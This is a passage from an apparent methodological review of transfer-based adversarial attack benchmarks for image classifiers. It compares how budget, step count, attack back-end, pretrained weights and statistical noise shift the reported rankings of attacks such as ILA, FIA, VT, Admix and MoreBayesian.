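| Difference | Effect on success rates | Attacks it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget (ε) | Usually raises them | Hardened surrogates and most generators |
| More steps | Raises most, but can lower those of momentum attacks | Attacks that converge slowly |
| Tuned settings | Usually raises them | Attacks that depend on a sensitive choice, such as a layer |
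| More copies per step | Raises them | Attacks that normally average many copies, if the benchmark doesn't equalise them |
| Stronger back-end | Raises most | Methods such as SGM that add something to image transformations |
| Newer pretrained weights | Probably lowers them when the victim uses the weights | Unclear |
| Victim's usual preprocessing | Lowers them slightly | Probably attacks with coarse perturbations |
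| Saving images to 8-bit files | Has little effect unless the format also compresses the image | Probably attacks with coarse perturbations, if it does |

The disagreements described earlier fit this pattern. Admix's change of rank is probably due to the number of copies, FIA's may be due to the number of steps or the choice of layer, and DRA's is mostly due to the budget and back-end.

TA-Bench shows how much some of these differences matter by changing them while keeping most other conditions fixed. The table uses the same nine rows as the comparison of victims above.

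| Change | Other conditions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine victims to 15 others | Plain I-FGSM, 8/255 | 0.95 |
| Budget of 8/255 to 16/255 | Plain I-FGSM, nine victims | 1.00 |
| Plain I-FGSM to the strong back-end | 15 other victims, 8/255 | 0.28 |

The back-end changes the order far more than the other two do. Doubling the budget barely affects these methods on plain I-FGSM, but it reorders some retrained surrogates on the strong back-end. A larger budget can even weaken an attack. Yu and colleagues found that IR transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at 32/255.

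The best settings also change with the back-end. When Li and colleagues tuned feature attacks on plain I-FGSM, a middle layer worked best, as Zhao and colleagues also found. For ILA, FIA and NAA, that layer was the second stage of ResNet-50. On the strong back-end, the fourth and presumably last stage was best for all three. If Li and colleagues had kept the second stage there, they would have underestimated these methods.

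### The same attack at very different levels

Some differences between benchmarks are hard to trace to the published settings. Three groups attacked Inception-v3 from ResNet-50 at 16/255:

| Study | Attack | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Plain iterative | 50 | 43.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Plain iterative | 40 | 12.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Plain iterative | 10 | 17.7% |
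| Zhao and colleagues | Momentum | 10 | 55.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Momentum | 10 | 37.4% |

The number of steps can't be the main cause, because Yu and colleagues' 40-step attack does worse than Wang and colleagues' ten-step one. The two momentum attacks take the same number of steps but differ by 18 points.

Different pretrained weights are one possible cause. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of vision models, now offers more robust ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. Two papers can both report results for "ResNet-50" but use networks that behave quite differently. In TA-Bench, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but differ in training. When they are used as surrogates, their results on the 15 other victims span almost seven points.

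The ranking of attacks also differs between studies. Yu's and Wang's groups both used ResNet-50 to generate the nine attacks in the first table, counting PGD and I-FGSM as the same attack. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.80 on VGG-16 and 0.34 on a vision transformer. On this transformer, the ranking differed more between the two groups' benchmarks than it did between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 in Yu's benchmark.

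The rankings from Yu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues may differ partly because Wang and colleagues add momentum to DI, TI, SGM, LinBP and IR. VT also contributes to the difference. It ranks seventh on the transformer in Yu and colleagues' results and first in Wang and colleagues', and without it the correlation between the two rankings rises to 0.61.

Preprocessing and file formats probably explain little of this. In TA-Bench, restoring the victims' usual preprocessing raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points. Rounding pixels to whole numbers should matter even less. If a pixel starts at a whole number, rounding it after ten steps of 1.6/255 moves it by at most 0.4/255, a fortieth of the budget. Steps of 1/255, as in TA-Bench, need no rounding if the attack starts from an ordinary image.

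Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as either PNG or JPG files, but only PNG keeps the rounded pixel values exactly. JPG compression discards fine detail and can act as a defence, so a benchmark that saves images as JPGs may favour coarse perturbations.

### How much of a lead could be noise?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on n independently chosen images, the standard error of its measured success rate is

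$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% success, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 5,000. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a measured rate of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate from 47% to 53%.

A comparison of two attacks on the same images depends only on the images where their results differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only attack A fools the victim on 60 and only attack B does on 40. A leads by two percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.0 point. Testing each attack on a separate set of 1,000 images would give a standard error of about 2.2 points at 50% success. Researchers could easily report the more precise same-image comparison, since they already have the results for each image.

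The results of randomised attacks also vary from run to run. Zhao and colleagues measured standard deviations of up to 1.3 points, so the difference between two such attacks, each run once, could have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. They note that the original work on the 23 attacks included no statistical analysis.

Testing more images or repeating runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of victims. DeCoWA's lead over BSR ranges from 9.9 points on one defence to −16.0 on the transformer PiT. If the 12 models were a random sample of possible victims, DeCoWA's average lead of 1.0 point would have a standard error of 2.2. The models are not a random sample, but the calculation shows why the average lead can't establish which attack is better in general.

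The rank correlations are uncertain too. With nine attacks, two unrelated orders would often produce a correlation as far from zero as 0.35. On DyNN-R50/96, five of the nine attacks score within 1.4 points of one another, so their order may be partly chance. The difference between 0.95 and −0.03 is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 0.28 and 0.38 means little.

A measure more detailed than success or failure could help when most attacks fail. Gu and colleagues describe one that records how far the correct label falls in the victim's ranking of possible labels. An attack that moves the correct label to fifth place would score higher than one that moves it to second, although the usual measure counts both as successes. A benchmark would also need to record the victim's confidence to distinguish between attacks that fail to change the top label.

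### When benchmark authors test their own attacks

Researchers who invented an attack know how to configure it and may set up competing attacks less carefully. Results from other groups are the best check on this.

MoreBayesian does fairly well both in TA-Bench, which its inventors ran, and in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. In TA-Bench, it is the best retrained surrogate on the strong back-end. Wang and colleagues list it as MBA, and its 74.1% average is the highest among the attacks they classify as ensembles. It also beats LGV, its closest relative, in both benchmarks.

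The evidence for ILA++, which three of TA-Bench's four authors invented, is less consistent. On plain I-FGSM in TA-Bench, it slightly outperforms the original ILA. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where it appears as YAILA, it averages 28.4% on the 12 models other than the surrogate, compared with 34.5% for ILA and 33.1% for momentum alone. The layer or the back-end could explain why the benchmarks disagree, so the disagreement doesn't show that the inventors favoured their own method.

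Wang co-invented VT, and he uses it in his benchmark as a standard that later attacks should beat. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Yu and colleagues found VT with momentum worse than momentum alone on 16 of 17 victims. But two groups that did not invent VT, Zhao and colleagues and Niu and colleagues, found it clearly better than momentum. When the surrogate was ViT-B/16, Yu and colleagues' version of VT fooled it only 95.1% of the time, while their other attacks all reached 100%. Their result may therefore reflect a poor configuration.

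Admix, another of Wang's attacks, has less support from other groups. Admix beats DI in his benchmark, probably because the two attacks use unequal numbers of copies, but that choice favours his own method.
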